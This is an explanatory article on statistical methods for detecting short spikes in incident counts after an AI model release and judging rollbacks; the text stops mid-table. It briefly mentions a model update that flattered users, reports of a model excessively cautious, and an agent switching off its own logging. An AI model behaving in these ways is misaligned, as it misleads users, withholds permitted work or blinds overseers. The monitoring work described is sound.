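# Detecting temporary spikes in counts of deployed-model incidents and deciding when they justify a rollback

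## Incident counts, baselines and rollbacks

After a developer releases an AI model, users complain about faults, automatic filters flag suspicious outputs, and staff investigate some of the cases. Weekly counts of these events will jump sooner or later. A jump can mean that a newly released version of the model behaves badly, in which case the developer may withdraw it and restore the previous version (a rollback). A jump can also happen by chance, because counts of uncommon events rise and fall even when neither the model nor its users have changed. Factories that watch for defects and health agencies that watch for outbreaks have long had the same problem, and much of the statistics for handling it comes from them.

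OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timetable of a rollback in April 2025. The company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Staff watched early usage and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday they had seen enough to act. Late that night they edited the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

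The Sunday edit was a patch, a repair that leaves the new version in place. A restriction also keeps the new version but limits its use, such as by switching off a tool or closing a feature to some users. A rollback removes the whole version, including the good changes. The advantage is that nobody has to understand the fault first. OpenAI had already restored the old version while it was still working out what had gone wrong.

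The drawback is that the old version's own faults return with it. In October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model in ChatGPT's free tier, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), the company's own safety document showed the new version making more factual errors than the version of three weeks earlier, on all six measures. Going back would have bought accuracy at the price of longer and presumably more flattering answers. (Presumably, because OpenAI published no comparison of the flattery.)

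### What goes into a count

Monitoring of deployed AI systems is new, and few of its practices are settled. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published in March by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-4, draws on three workshops and 87 papers to describe the difficulties practitioners face. It calls best practices, validated methods and common terminology "nascent". Much of its evidence is anonymous remarks from the spring of 2025, so it is a better guide to what practitioners find hard than to how often they make mistakes. NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (November 2026) still lists monitoring, evidence collection and the sharing of incident information as future work. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which US agencies now write in place of "AI" because of an executive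 order (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*).

User reports are the quickest thing to count and probably the least reliable. One workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that people tend to ignore automated requests for feedback, or that only the unhappy ones answer. Complaints may also be wrong. РБК-Украина's *Claude сам себе придумывает правила*, citing TechCrunch, reports that over one weekend a number of users accused Anthropic's model Claude of sabotaging their work. Anthropic denied any intent and attributed the cases to errors and excessive caution. Each such complaint would have raised a count of user reports, even if none was confirmed as sabotage.

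Classifier flags come from a second program that scores the model's outputs and marks those that look harmful. A classifier can cover every conversation, but it misses some harmful outputs and flags some harmless ones, and its error rate can change when the developer retunes it. Confirmed incidents, which an investigator has checked, are closest to what the developer wants to know, but they come late. Dolin and colleagues, whom Rao and colleagues cite, call verified labels for deployed systems "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

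Whichever of these a developer counts, the definition has to stay the same from week to week, because small changes in wording can add or remove cases. For example, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's rules or safeguards. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. An agent that switches off its own logging unprompted therefore counts, but one that does so because an attacker hid an instruction in a web page does not. A developer who started including attacker-directed cases in July would see the count jump that month with no change in the model.

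Public incident databases do not share a definition either. Each "uses its own criteria", according to Agarwal and Nene, quoted by Rao and colleagues. A workshop participant also complained that the incidents in them depend heavily on news coverage. A count from such a database can therefore rise because journalists have become interested. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, consistent terms for classifying incidents were still being discussed at NIST's May 2026 workshop.

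The definition of an incident also limits what a monitor can detect. Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, it had no deployment test that tracked sycophancy. It tried the update on a small number of users, much as in a canary release (serving a new version to a small random share of traffic first), and those users seemed to like it. Counting thumbs-down clicks would have been a poor way to detect the sycophancy, since many people enjoyed it.

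A count also needs a time period. Weekly counts even out the difference between working days and weekends, but they are slow. The GPT-4o rollback began four days after the first day of the rollout, so a weekly count would not have produced one complete post-release figure. Daily counts arrive sooner but are smaller, and small counts vary more in proportion to their size. Rao and colleagues list how often to monitor as an open question.

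Finally, incident counts depend on exposure, the amount of use that could have produced incidents. Twenty incidents in two million conversations is the same rate as ten in one million, so a developer whose user numbers have doubled should expect the count to double too, other things being equal.

### How far a steady count wanders

The baseline is the count expected when nothing unusual is happening. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that monitors need baselines, and then "deviation thresholds" that trigger a review or a correction. One participant added that it was unclear what the plan is after someone detects an anomaly. A threshold is hard to choose without knowing how much the counts vary when nothing has changed. The usual starting point for estimating that variation is the Poisson distribution.

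Suppose that incidents happen independently of one another, at a constant average rate of λ (lambda) per week. Then the probability of seeing exactly k incidents in a week is

P(N = k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

where N is the week's count, e is the constant 2.718…, and k! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to k. With λ = 10, the probability of exactly 10 incidents is only about 12.5 percent, one week in eight. In about 96 weeks out of 100 the count falls somewhere from 4 to 16. So a model with an unchanging fault rate can produce 6 incidents one week and 14 the next. The variance of a Poisson count (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean itself, which makes the typical deviation here √10, or about 3.2. Real incident counts often scatter more widely than that, a property called overdispersion. One popular post that prompts thirty people to file the same complaint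 is enough to break the assumption of independence.

Suppose a week has 17 incidents. The p-value is the probability of a count at least that high if nothing has changed. For a Poisson count with mean 10, it is 0.027, or roughly one week in 37. The probability that nothing has changed, which people often confuse with the p-value, also depends on how often models go wrong, and the p-value calculation doesn't include that.

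A developer might decide to investigate whenever a week's count reaches 17. In a steady year, this rule would still produce about 1.4 false alarms on average. If the true rate rises to 18 a week, the rule's power, meaning its probability of detecting the rise, is about 62 percent in any single week. Raising the threshold to 21 cuts false alarms to about one in twelve years, but the power drops to 27 percent. With a single week's count, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Reducing both requires more data, such as the combined counts from several weeks.

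A likelihood ratio compares two explanations by dividing the probability of the observed count under one by its probability under the other. A count of 17 has a probability of 0.094 under a raised rate of 18 and 0.013 under the ordinary rate of 10, so the ratio is about 7 in favor of the raised rate. A count of 13 gives a ratio of 0.7, which is weak evidence for the ordinary rate even though 13 is above 10. If weeks are independent, their ratios multiply, so a run of moderately high weeks can add up to strong evidence for the raised rate even if none of them would be remarkable alone.

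### Four shapes

The meaning of a rise in incidents depends a good deal on how the count changes afterward. The table gives expected counts for eight weeks, without chance variation.

| Shape | Wk 1 | Wk 2 | Wk 3 | Wk 4 | Wk 5 | Wk 6 | Wk 7 | Wk 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single odd week | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Temporary shift | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
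| Level shift | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Trend | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 24 |

A single odd week might come from a batch of duplicate reports. A temporary shift, or spike, starts on one date and ends on a later one, as when attackers discover a trick that works until somebody fixes the vulnerability. After a level shift, the count does not return to its earlier level. A new model version with a lasting fault would produce a level shift, and so would a new "report" button that users find easier to reach. A trend has no starting date and often reflects only growing use.

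The odd week, the temporary shift and the level shift are identical up to week 4, and the two shifts stay identical until the end of week 6. No statistical method can therefore tell the two shifts apart from the counts alone before week 7. Chance variation makes real series even harder to tell apart, since the counts might be 14, 23, 17 where the table has 20, 20, 20.

### An invented year of counts

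In this invented example, a developer counts incidents for 52 weeks. In 48 ordinary weeks, the counts scatter around 10 and total 480. In weeks 31 to 34, the counts are 17, 19, 21 and 16, which total 73, an average of 18.25 a week. At the baseline rate, those four weeks would have had about 40 incidents, so the spike added about 33 extra. The weeks on either side of the spike have exactly 10 incidents each, which gives it sharp edges that are rarely seen in real data.

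Seen from the end of the year, the shape is obvious. The developer, though, meets the numbers one at a time. Week 31 closes with 17, and a steady system does that or worse about once in 37 weeks. Week 32 brings 19 and week 33 brings 21, and by now chance is a poor explanation, but a temporary shift and a lasting one would both look like this. Week 34, at 16, is a little lower and still high. Only week 35, with its 10, gives a real sign that the rise is over. (If the rate were still 18, a count of 10 or less would turn up about 3 percent of the time.)

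If the new version did cause the spike and a rollback works at once, rolling back at the end of week 31 could have prevented at most 26 of the 33 extra incidents (the 9, 11 and 6 in the following three weeks). That maximum falls to 17 at the end of week 32 and 6 at the end of week 33. By the time the count of 10 arrives, there are no extra incidents left to prevent. The central difficulty with temporary spikes is that a developer knows a spike was temporary only after it has ended, but a rollback is most useful before then.

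Waiting to see whether the rate falls again is also risky. If the rate had risen to 18 and stayed there, each further week of waiting would have added about eight incidents. A retrospective test, which an analyst applies once to the finished series, can use the return to 10 as evidence. In online detection, the developer applies a rule after each new count, so at the end of week 32 the rule can use only the thirty ordinary weeks and the counts of 17 and 19 that followed.

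## Testing for a rise that later reverts

A retrospective test usually starts from the epidemic change-point model, in which counts rise and then return to their earlier level. "Epidemic" refers only to this shape, so the incidents don't have to be contagious.

The data cover n weeks, here 52. The model has two unknown dates, a and b. The expected weekly count is λ through week a, μ from week a + 1 through week b, and λ again after week b. The null hypothesis is that μ equals λ, in which case nothing changed and the two dates have no meaning. The alternative is that μ differs from λ for some pair of dates. *Alternating Pruned Dynamic Programming for Multiple Epidemic Change-Point Estimation* (2019) calls the outer segments the "normal state" and the middle one the "epidemic state".

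The outer segments share a single parameter, so the developer can estimate the baseline from all 48 ordinary weeks, including the 18 after the spike. But sharing the parameter makes the model wrong if the count later settles at a new level, say 13.

### From miscarriages to change points

Levin and Kline (1985), in *The cusum test of homogeneity with an application in spontaneous abortion epidemiology*, studied five years of miscarriage data from one New York City hospital. They wanted to know whether the proportions of miscarriages with particular chromosomal abnormalities had stayed constant over that time. Markevičiūtė, Račkauskas and Suquet (2018), in *Testing epidemic change in nearly nonstationary process with statistics based on residuals*, credit them with the first formulation of the problem, at about the same time as a group of neurophysiologists. (A neuron that fires faster for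 a while and then goes back to its spontaneous rate has the same shape.)

Levin and Kline adapted the CUSUM, a running sum that inspectors use to raise alarms. In their version, the analyst chooses the smallest increase worth detecting and subtracts half of it from each week's excess over the baseline. The analyst then adds up the results for every possible window of consecutive weeks and keeps the largest total. Suppose the developer cares about increases of at least 5 incidents a week. Weeks 31 to 34 exceed the baseline by 7, 9, 11 and 6, so they contribute 4.5, 6.5, 8.5 and 3.5, a total of 23. Week 35 is at the baseline, so including it would lower the total by 2.5, and the best window therefore ends at week 34.

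In *Tests for change-points with epidemic alternatives*, Yao (1993) compared this statistic with four others. In *Power Study on Testing Epidemic Alternatives*, Li (2013) objected that all five assume the variance is known, which it rarely is. Estimating it from the same data is a problem because the spike inflates the estimate.

Rejecting the hypothesis of a constant rate also doesn't establish that the rate rose abruptly and later dropped back abruptly. In *Detecting Change-Points in Epidemic Models*, Chen, Li and Zhou applied their test to 52 weekly flu counts from Mexico. The test statistic was 32.3 against a critical value of 7.89, and the test placed the epidemic state between late October 2005 and March 2006. But the counts climbed gradually, from 630 in late August to 1,540 in late December, and then gradually fell, which looks like an ordinary flu season. The result is good evidence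 that the rate wasn't constant, but it gives no particular reason to believe that the rate changed abruptly on the two estimated dates.

### Why a test for one lasting change misses the spike

A test designed for a level shift compares the average before some date with the average after it. Suppose the first 30 weeks of the invented series total 300 incidents, the four high weeks total 73, and the last 18 weeks total 180. The average is 10 incidents a week through week 30 and (73 + 180) / 22 = 11.5 from week 31 onward, because the 18 ordinary weeks dilute the four high ones. The apparent rise is therefore 1.5 incidents a week, whereas it would have been 8.25 if the rate had stayed at 18.25 until the end of the year.

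The same thing is visible in the running total. Let S_k be the number of incidents in the first k weeks, and let

D_k = S_k − (k/n) × S_n

be the difference between that total and what an even spread of the year's 553 incidents would give. By week 30 an even spread would give 319, so D is −19. The spike then lifts it to +11.4 by week 34, after which it drifts back to zero. (Assume that chance variation in the ordinary weeks never pushes D further out than this.)

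A common test for a single change divides the largest value of |D_k| by σ√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a weekly count. With the Poisson assumption, σ is the square root of the mean, √10.63 = 3.26, so σ√n is 23.5. The result is 19 / 23.5 = 0.81, below the 5 percent critical value of 1.36, and a steady series would produce 0.81 or more over half the time. The test used only the larger of D's two excursions from zero, although D moved by 30.5 during the spike. A test that uses the whole movement should be better at detecting the spike.

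### The largest gap

Take any window of ℓ weeks, from week i + 1 to week j. It contains S_j − S_i incidents. Its proportional share of the year's total is (ℓ/n) × S_n. The gap between the two is

(S_j − S_i) − (ℓ/n) × S_n = D_j − D_i.

So the largest gap over all windows is the highest value of D minus the lowest. If the window ends at the last week, D_j is zero and the gap reduces to the single-change quantity, as Li points out. For weeks 31 to 34, the gap is 73 − (4/52) × 553 = 30.5.

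To judge whether 30.5 is large, the developer needs to know how far D wanders when nothing has changed. If the weekly counts are independent with variance σ², the variance of D_k is σ² × k × (1 − k/n). This is largest halfway through the series, where it equals σ²n/4. The typical wandering is therefore proportional to σ√n, and dividing by σ√n gives a number that analysts can compare across series of different lengths and noise levels:

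R = (largest gap) / (σ√n).

When n is large, R is distributed approximately like the range of a Brownian bridge, which is the bridge's highest point minus its lowest. Brownian motion is a continuous random path whose movements over separate intervals are independent and normally distributed, with variance proportional to the length of the interval. A Brownian bridge is Brownian motion that starts at zero and is conditioned to return to zero at the end. D also starts and ends at zero, and for large n, D / (σ√n) behaves approximately like a Brownian bridge whatever the exact distribution of the counts, for much the same reason that averages of many independent numbers are approximately normal.

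For the invented series, R is 30.5 / 23.5 = 1.30. Some authors use the square, which is 1.68. *Epidemic change-point detection in general integer-valued time series* (Diop and Kengne, 2021) gives a simulated 5 percent critical value of 2.97 for the square. Since 1.68 is below 2.97, the test does not reject the hypothesis of no change.

It isn't a near miss either. The probability that the range of a Brownian bridge exceeds x is approximately

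2 × (4x² − 1) × e^(−2x²)

for values of x in this region, which comes to 0.40 at x = 1.30. Two steady years in five would look at least this uneven. A spike of the same height would have had to last six weeks to pass the threshold.

Estimating the variance directly from the series would make the result worse. Li shows that an episode of height c and length ℓ adds, on average, c² × ℓ(n − ℓ) / (n(n − 1)) to the sample variance. Here that adds about 4.9 to an ordinary variance of about 10, so R would fall to roughly 1.09. A taller spike increases both the gap and the divisor.

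### Scanning every window

A scan statistic is the highest score among all windows, where each window's score measures how well a raised rate explains its counts. *Spatio-temporal epidemiology of the tuberculosis incidence rate in Iran 2008 to 2018* traces the method to work by Naus in 1965, which Kulldorff extended from 1997. Epidemiologists still use it. *Mapping High‐Rate Clusters of Animal Contact‐Related Human Salmonella enterica Single‐State Outbreaks* describes a search for clusters in space and time among American outbreaks from 2009 to 2022.

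The likelihood ratios of independent weeks multiply, so their logarithms add. If a window of ℓ weeks contains c incidents, the baseline is λ and the raised rate is μ, the sum is

log-likelihood ratio = c × ln(μ/λ) − ℓ × (μ − λ).

With a baseline of 10 and a raised rate of 18, the four high weeks give 73 × ln(1.8) − 32 = 10.9.

The developer doesn't actually know either rate, so each hypothesis gets the rates that fit it best. If nothing changed, the best estimate for every week is 553/52 = 10.63. If weeks 31 to 34 were different, the best estimates are 73/4 = 18.25 inside the window and 480/48 = 10 outside it. Both fits predict a yearly total of exactly 553, so the terms that don't involve a logarithm cancel. What remains is

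c × ln(c/E) + (C − c) × ln((C − c)/(C − E)),

where C is the total of 553 and E = ℓC/n = 42.5 is the window's proportional share. The first part is 39.4 and the second is −29.5, which leaves 9.9. The counts are about 20,000 times as probable under the spike as under a constant rate.

That number overstates the evidence for a spike, because the rates were fitted to the same counts. For a window chosen in advance, the standard correction is to double the log-likelihood ratio, take the square root, and give it a plus sign for a rise or a minus sign for a fall. If nothing has changed, this signed root approximately follows a standard normal distribution. Here it is √(2 × 9.9) = 4.45, and a value at least that high would occur by chance about once in 230,000 tries.

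But the developer didn't choose weeks 31 to 34 in advance. They searched the whole year and reported the most unusual window, which would look somewhat unusual even if the incident rate had been steady. Suppose the search covered every window from one to eight weeks long. There are 52 windows of one week, 51 of two weeks and so on down to 45 of eight weeks, 388 in all. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by the number of windows, because the probability of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities. The corrected p-value is about 0.002, so the scan still rejects the null hypothesis by a wide margin.

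Multiplying by 388 is stricter than necessary because overlapping windows, such as weeks 31–34 and weeks 31–35, give nearly the same test. Vexler (2006) notes that most results on the significance level of such maximized tests are complex and hold only for long series. Simulation is often easier. A computer scatters 553 incidents at random over 52 weeks, finds the highest-scoring window and repeats this many thousands of times. The p-value is the share of runs in which that window scores at least 9.9.

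Any correction has to cover every window the developer could have reported, so the developer should fix the range of window lengths before anyone looks at the graph. The choice of range matters little in this case. Even allowing every length up to 51 weeks, which gives 1,377 windows, still gives a corrected p-value of 0.006. However, testing only single weeks would have missed the rise, which is convincing over the four weeks together but not in any one of them. The highest week has 21 incidents against a baseline of 10, which gives a one-week p-value of 0.0016, or 0.08 after multiplying by the 52 weeks.

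### Why the two tests disagree

The two tests use the same 52 numbers and the same Poisson assumption, but one detects nothing unusual and the other gives a p-value of 0.002. The results differ because the tests divide by different quantities.

The number of incidents varies less in a short window than in a long one. In the invented series, the standard deviation of the gap is σ × √(ℓ(1 − ℓ/n)) = 6.3 incidents for a four-week window and 11.8 for a 26-week window. A gap of 30.5 is therefore 4.9 standard deviations for the four-week window but would be only 2.6 for the 26-week window. The scan accounts for this difference, but R divides every gap by 23.5 regardless of window length. Under R, a four-week window therefore needs a gap of about 40.5 to be significant, which is 6.5 of its own standard deviations. The same gap is about 3.4 standard deviations for a 26-week window.

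R is therefore a test for long episodes. A rise from 10 to 13.3 a week would be enough to reject the null hypothesis if it lasted half the year. Adding more history makes short spikes harder to detect, even though knowing the baseline better should make them easier to find. If the developer had 260 weeks of data instead of 52, with the same four-week spike and an unchanged baseline, the gap would grow slightly to 32.5, but σ√n would grow to 51, so R would drop from 1.30 to 0.63.

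Weighted statistics correct this by also dividing the gap by a power of the window's length, ℓ. Markevičiūtė and colleagues use ℓ^α, where α = 0 gives the unweighted statistic. When α is close to ½, this is close to dividing each gap by its own standard deviation. Analysts call these Hölder-type statistics because the theory behind them uses Hölder norms, which measure how steeply a path can rise over short distances.

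In standardized form, the weight multiplies the unweighted result by (n/ℓ)^α. For the four-week spike, n/ℓ is 13, so 1.30 becomes 2.46 with α = 0.25 and 3.61 with α = 0.4. A half-year window with the same unweighted result would reach only 1.54 and 1.71. The old critical value of 1.72 (the square root of 2.97) doesn't apply to these weighted results, because the weights also magnify chance clusters in short windows. Each α needs its own, higher critical value.

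Weighting the statistic lets it detect shorter episodes in a long series. For a rise of fixed height, the unweighted statistic detects episodes whose length grows faster than √n, where n is the length of the series. With weights, the exponent falls from ½ to (½ − α)/(1 − α), which is one third for α = 0.25 and one sixth for α = 0.4. If the series becomes ten times as long, the required episode length grows by a factor of 3.2 without weights, 2.2 with α = 0.25 and 1.5 with α = 0.4.

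How large α can be depends on how often extreme counts occur, because with a large α one extreme week can dominate the statistic. Roughly, if the counts have finite moments up to order p (the average of the p-th power is finite), α can be at most ½ − 1/p. Poisson counts have finite moments of every order, so any α below ½ is allowed. If the counts are occasionally enormous, the limit on α may be much lower.

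Simulations by Chen and colleagues show the trade-off at a realistic series length. For each setting, they generated 100,000 series of 60 normally distributed values and ran all tests at the 5 percent level with an estimated variance. The likelihood-ratio statistic in the table divides each gap by its own standard deviation, as the scan approximately does.

| Height of the rise (standard deviations) | Length of the episode | Unweighted | Likelihood ratio, lengths 1–59 | Likelihood ratio, lengths 6–54 |
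|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 6 | 29% | 54% | 61% |
| 1.2 | 10 | 47% | 51% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 20 | 56% | 38% | 47% |
| 0.8 | 30 | 62% | 38% | 48% |

The percentages are the shares of series in which the test detected the episode. Weighting nearly doubles the power for a tall episode of six observations and costs a good deal for a low one that lasts half the series. Excluding very short and very long windows helps everywhere in the table, because fewer chance clusters compete with the real episode. (It would not help if the real episode were shorter than six.)

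In a thesis, Li proposed another statistic, which avoids estimating the variance, and claimed it beat the existing tests in every case. A revised version in the later paper does well on long episodes but detects only 41 percent of the six-observation episodes in the first row, compared with 54 or 61 percent for the likelihood ratio.

The scan seems the better default for incidents after a model release. Developers who are watching for trouble tend to fix it within weeks, so the spikes they need to find are usually short. A developer worried about a mild problem lasting half the year has reason to prefer R.

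### How small a spike can be found

Some spikes are too small for any test to detect reliably. Fromont, Grela and Le Guével (2021), in *Minimax and adaptive tests for detecting abrupt and possibly transitory changes*, work out how large a spike must be to be detectable when events follow a Poisson process. They fix the tolerated rates of false alarms and misses, then look for the smallest change that some test can detect within both limits, even in the worst case (the "minimax" standard).

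The size of a change can be measured as its height times the square root of its length, because the number of extra incidents grows in proportion to the length, while chance variation grows only with the square root of the length. By this measure, a rise of 8 incidents a week for 4 weeks is as large as a rise of 4 a week for 16 weeks.

The smallest detectable size depends on L, the overall volume of data, and on what the analyst knows beforehand. Each entry below omits a constant factor.

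| Unknown to the analyst | Smallest detectable temporary rise |
|---|---|
| Height only | 1/√L |
| Length only | 1/√L |
| Date, with or without the height | 1/√L |
| Height and length | √(log log L) / √L |
| Date and length, with or without the height | √(log L) / √L |

The third row shows, surprisingly, that if an analyst knows how long the episode lasts, not knowing when it began raises the smallest detectable rise by only a constant factor. The increase is greater when the length is unknown too. Fromont and colleagues remark that people commonly attribute this loss of sensitivity to the unknown date.

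The number of separate tests helps explain this. The largest of m independent chance results is typically about √(2 log m) standard deviations above average. If the length is fixed at one thirteenth of the year, there are about 13 windows that don't overlap, however much data each one contains. If the length is free, finer data allow shorter windows, and the number of separate windows grows roughly in proportion to L. If the start is known and only the length and height are free, it is enough to try about log L lengths, each half the previous one, which gives the double logarithm. Detecting a lasting rise never requires more than the double logarithm, because it has no unknown end date.

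None of these penalties is prohibitive, with one exception. With L = 500, √(log L) is about 2.5 and √(log log L) about 1.35, and both grow very slowly. For a single year of weekly counts, the constants matter at least as much, and the theorems don't give useful values for them. The exception is when both height and length are unknown and the height has no upper limit. The penalty is then infinite, because a rise can be very tall but so brief that it ends before producing a single incident. Fromont and colleagues exclude this case by capping the height.

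A related result, attributed to Arias-Castro and co-authors, does include a constant. For normal data and a spike of unknown date, length and height, no test is reliable in long series unless the spike's height in standard deviations, times the square root of its length, reaches about √(2 log n), where n is the length of the series. For 52 weeks that limit is 2.8. The invented spike measures 8.25 × √4 / √10 = 5.2, well above it.

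Now suppose a developer's baseline is 2 incidents a week and the rate doubles for three weeks. This rise measures only 2 × √3 / √2 = 2.4. The limit is a rough guide for counts this small, so a direct calculation is useful. Three weeks average 6 incidents at the baseline rate and 12 at the doubled rate. But a year at the baseline rate has 50 overlapping three-week windows, and on average one of them contains 12 or more incidents.

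If the developer had named the right three weeks in advance, perhaps because of a release, a total of at least 11 incidents would be significant at the 5 percent level. A doubled rate produces that many about 65 percent of the time. Searching all 388 windows with the Bonferroni correction raises the threshold to 18, and a doubled rate produces that many 6 percent of the time. Searching only three-week windows lowers the threshold to 16 and raises the power to 16 percent. A developer who had to search would therefore miss most such doublings, even with an exactly known baseline and the full year of data.

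With a baseline of 10 incidents a week, the same doubling for the same three weeks would raise the expected count from 30 to 60, and the scan would find it about 83 percent of the time. *Effect of relative risk and cluster configuration on the power* (1993), a simulation study of scans over time, also found that power depends strongly on the sample size and on how much the risk rises. With a baseline of 2 incidents a week, the doubling would have to last fifteen weeks to produce 60 expected incidents. A developer with counts this low may do better to count something more common, even if it is less serious.

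### The height in the best window

When the scan finds a spike, the average count in the best window tends to overestimate the spike's height. Even in a steady year, the best window has an above-average count, so the estimated rise is positive although the true rise is zero. When the spike is real, the scan tends to pick windows in which chance has added to the rise.

Part of the bias comes from how the scan chooses the edges of the window. Suppose the cause of the spike in the invented year was active for five weeks, and week 35 happened to have only 10 incidents. The true average for the episode would be 83/5 = 16.6 incidents a week. But the five-week window has a log-likelihood ratio of 8.0, compared with 9.9 for weeks 31 to 34, so the scan would leave out week 35 and the developer would report an average of 18.25. The dates are uncertain for the same reason. A window that ends at week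 33 scores 8.6, so the likelihood ratio favoring week 34 over week 33 as the end date is less than four.

The rest of the bias comes from reporting only significant results, and it is worst when power is low. In the example with a baseline of 2 incidents a week, the scan could detect the doubled rate of 4 only if the three weeks had at least 18 incidents. In cases that meet this threshold, the average total is 19.3, or 6.4 a week. The developer would estimate 4.4 extra incidents a week when there were really 2, and would overestimate what a rollback could prevent by the same factor.

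One remedy is to estimate the height of the spike from data that wasn't used to choose the window. If the scan used user reports, the developer can check how much classifier flags rose over the same four weeks. This works only if the same chance events don't affect both counts. A popular post that leads thirty people to complain may also lead them to try the prompt themselves, which would raise the number of flags too.

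## How counts vary when nothing has changed

The scan's p-value of 0.002 for weeks 31 to 34 depends on the Poisson assumption that the variance of ordinary weekly counts equals their mean. If ordinary weeks vary more than that, a run like 17, 19, 21 and 16 will occur by chance more often. *Variable selection in a specific regression time series of counts* (2023) notes that count series are often overdispersed. Incident counts probably are too, for reasons unrelated to the model getting worse.

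### Where the extra variance comes from

A single fault can produce many reports. Suppose faults occur independently, 6.25 times a week on average. Four faults in five lead to one report each, and one in five leads to four. The average is then 1.6 reports per fault and 10 reports a week, the same baseline as before. The variance of the weekly total is the average number of faults times the average squared number of reports per fault, which is 6.25 × (0.8 × 1² + 0.2 × 4²) = 25. The dispersion factor (variance divided by mean) is therefore 2.5 instead of 1, even though most faults produce only one report.

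Reporters also copy one another. When someone posts a screenshot, other people try the same prompt or remember a similar conversation, then file their own reports. Copies that arrive in the same week make the batch larger, but those that arrive a week later also make successive counts depend on each other, which requires a different kind of model.

If users have incidents independently and each at a constant rate, the total count is Poisson even when the rates differ between users, because a sum of independent Poisson counts is itself Poisson. Extra variance appears when the mix of users changes from week to week, for example because one large customer runs a big job only in some weeks. If the total rate is 6 in half the weeks and 14 in the other half, the mean is still 10 but the variance is 26, with 10 from Poisson scatter and 16 from the changing rate.

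The negative binomial distribution describes a rate that varies more smoothly. Each week's rate comes from a gamma distribution (a flexible distribution for positive quantities) with mean μ, and the count is Poisson at that rate. The variance of the count is

Var(N) = μ + μ²/r,

where a smaller r means a more variable rate. With μ = 10 and r = 6.67, the variance is 10 + 15 = 25, the same as for the batches.

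The two explanations give the same dispersion factor in ordinary weeks but different ones in busier weeks. If use of the product doubles, the factor for batches stays at 2.5, because only the number of batches changes. Under the negative binomial with the same r, the factor rises to 1 + 20/6.67 = 4. A developer with a growing product should therefore check whether the factor has grown too.

Overdispersion makes simple thresholds produce many more false alarms. Investigating every week with 17 or more incidents gives about 1.4 false alarms a year if counts are Poisson, but about 5.5 if they are negative binomial with the same mean and a variance of 25. With the stricter threshold of 21, the rate rises from one false alarm in twelve years to nearly two a year.

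Some series also have more zeros than a Poisson or negative binomial distribution predicts. In a zero-inflated model, the count is zero with probability π and otherwise follows one of those distributions. Suppose the count is Poisson with a baseline of 2 incidents a week, and the reporting form is broken in one week out of five. Then 31 percent of weeks have no incidents, compared with 14 percent for the Poisson alone, and the variance is 1.4 times the mean. Earlier zero-inflated models for dependent counts kept π constant. *An Integer GARCH model for a Poisson process with time varying zero-inflation* (2022) lets it change over time, which would suit a team that files few reports during holidays. At a baseline of 10 incidents a week, a Poisson count is zero with a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so a developer who sees a zero should check the logging first.

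### When one week affects the next

The integer-valued autoregressive model, or INAR, treats each count as survivors plus new arrivals:

Y_t = α ∘ Y_(t−1) + e_t.

Here Y_t is the count in week t and e_t is the number of new incidents. The symbol ∘ means that each of last week's incidents independently carries over with probability α, perhaps because nobody resolved it and the user complained again. If α is 0.3 and 7 new incidents arrive in an average week, the long-run mean is 7/(1 − 0.3) = 10. After a week with 20 incidents, about 6 carry over, so the expected count is 13 the next week and 10.9 the week after.

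Pedeli and Fried (2023), in *Intervention analysis for integer-valued autoregressive models*, point out that if the new arrivals are Poisson, the count in any single week is too. The variance then equals the mean, so the dispersion factor is 1 even though the weeks are not independent. A developer who checked only the dispersion factor would miss this dependence.

The INGARCH model (integer-valued generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity) makes the expected count depend on the past:

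Y_t ~ Poisson(λ_t), with λ_t = ω + α × Y_(t−1) + β × λ_(t−1).

The coefficient α carries over part of last week's count, and β carries over part of last week's expected count. The series has a stable long-run distribution if α + β is below 1, a condition that *Theory and Inference for a Class of Observation-driven Models* (2012) extends to models with longer memories. With ω = 2, α = 0.3 and β = 0.5, the mean is again 10. If 20 incidents occur in a week when 10 were expected, the next week's expected count is 2 + 6 + 5 = 13, which is 3 above the mean. That excess then shrinks by only a fifth each week, to 2.4 and then 1.9.

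Without the β term, the model is called INARCH. With ω = 7 and α = 0.3, it gives the same expected counts as the INAR example, but an old incident can now lead to several new ones instead of surviving at most once. This fits copying better than it fits unresolved complaints. *Changepoint tests for INARCH time series* (Franke, Kirch and Tadjuidje Kamgaing, 2011) applies the model to epileptic seizures, which stress the brain and make further seizures more likely. The paper also gives the variance, which implies a dispersion factor of 1/(1 − α²). For α = 0.3 that is only 1.10, and a factor of 2.5 would require an α of about 0.77. Strongly overdispersed counts therefore usually need an extension, such as Zhu's 2011 version of INGARCH, which replaces the Poisson distribution with a negative binomial and is described in *Bayesian estimation for novel geometric INGARCH model* (2024).

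### The invented spike in noisier data

Now suppose the 48 ordinary weeks of the invented series still average 10 but have a variance of 25, and that weeks are independent. The four high weeks keep their counts.

A common adjustment divides the log-likelihood ratio by the dispersion factor, here 2.5, which reduces it from 9.9 to 4.0. The signed root drops from 4.45 to 4.45/√2.5 = 2.8. The table shows how this changes the p-value for weeks 31 to 34.

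| Dispersion factor | Signed root | p-value if named in advance | p-value after searching 388 windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.45 | 0.000004 | 0.002 |
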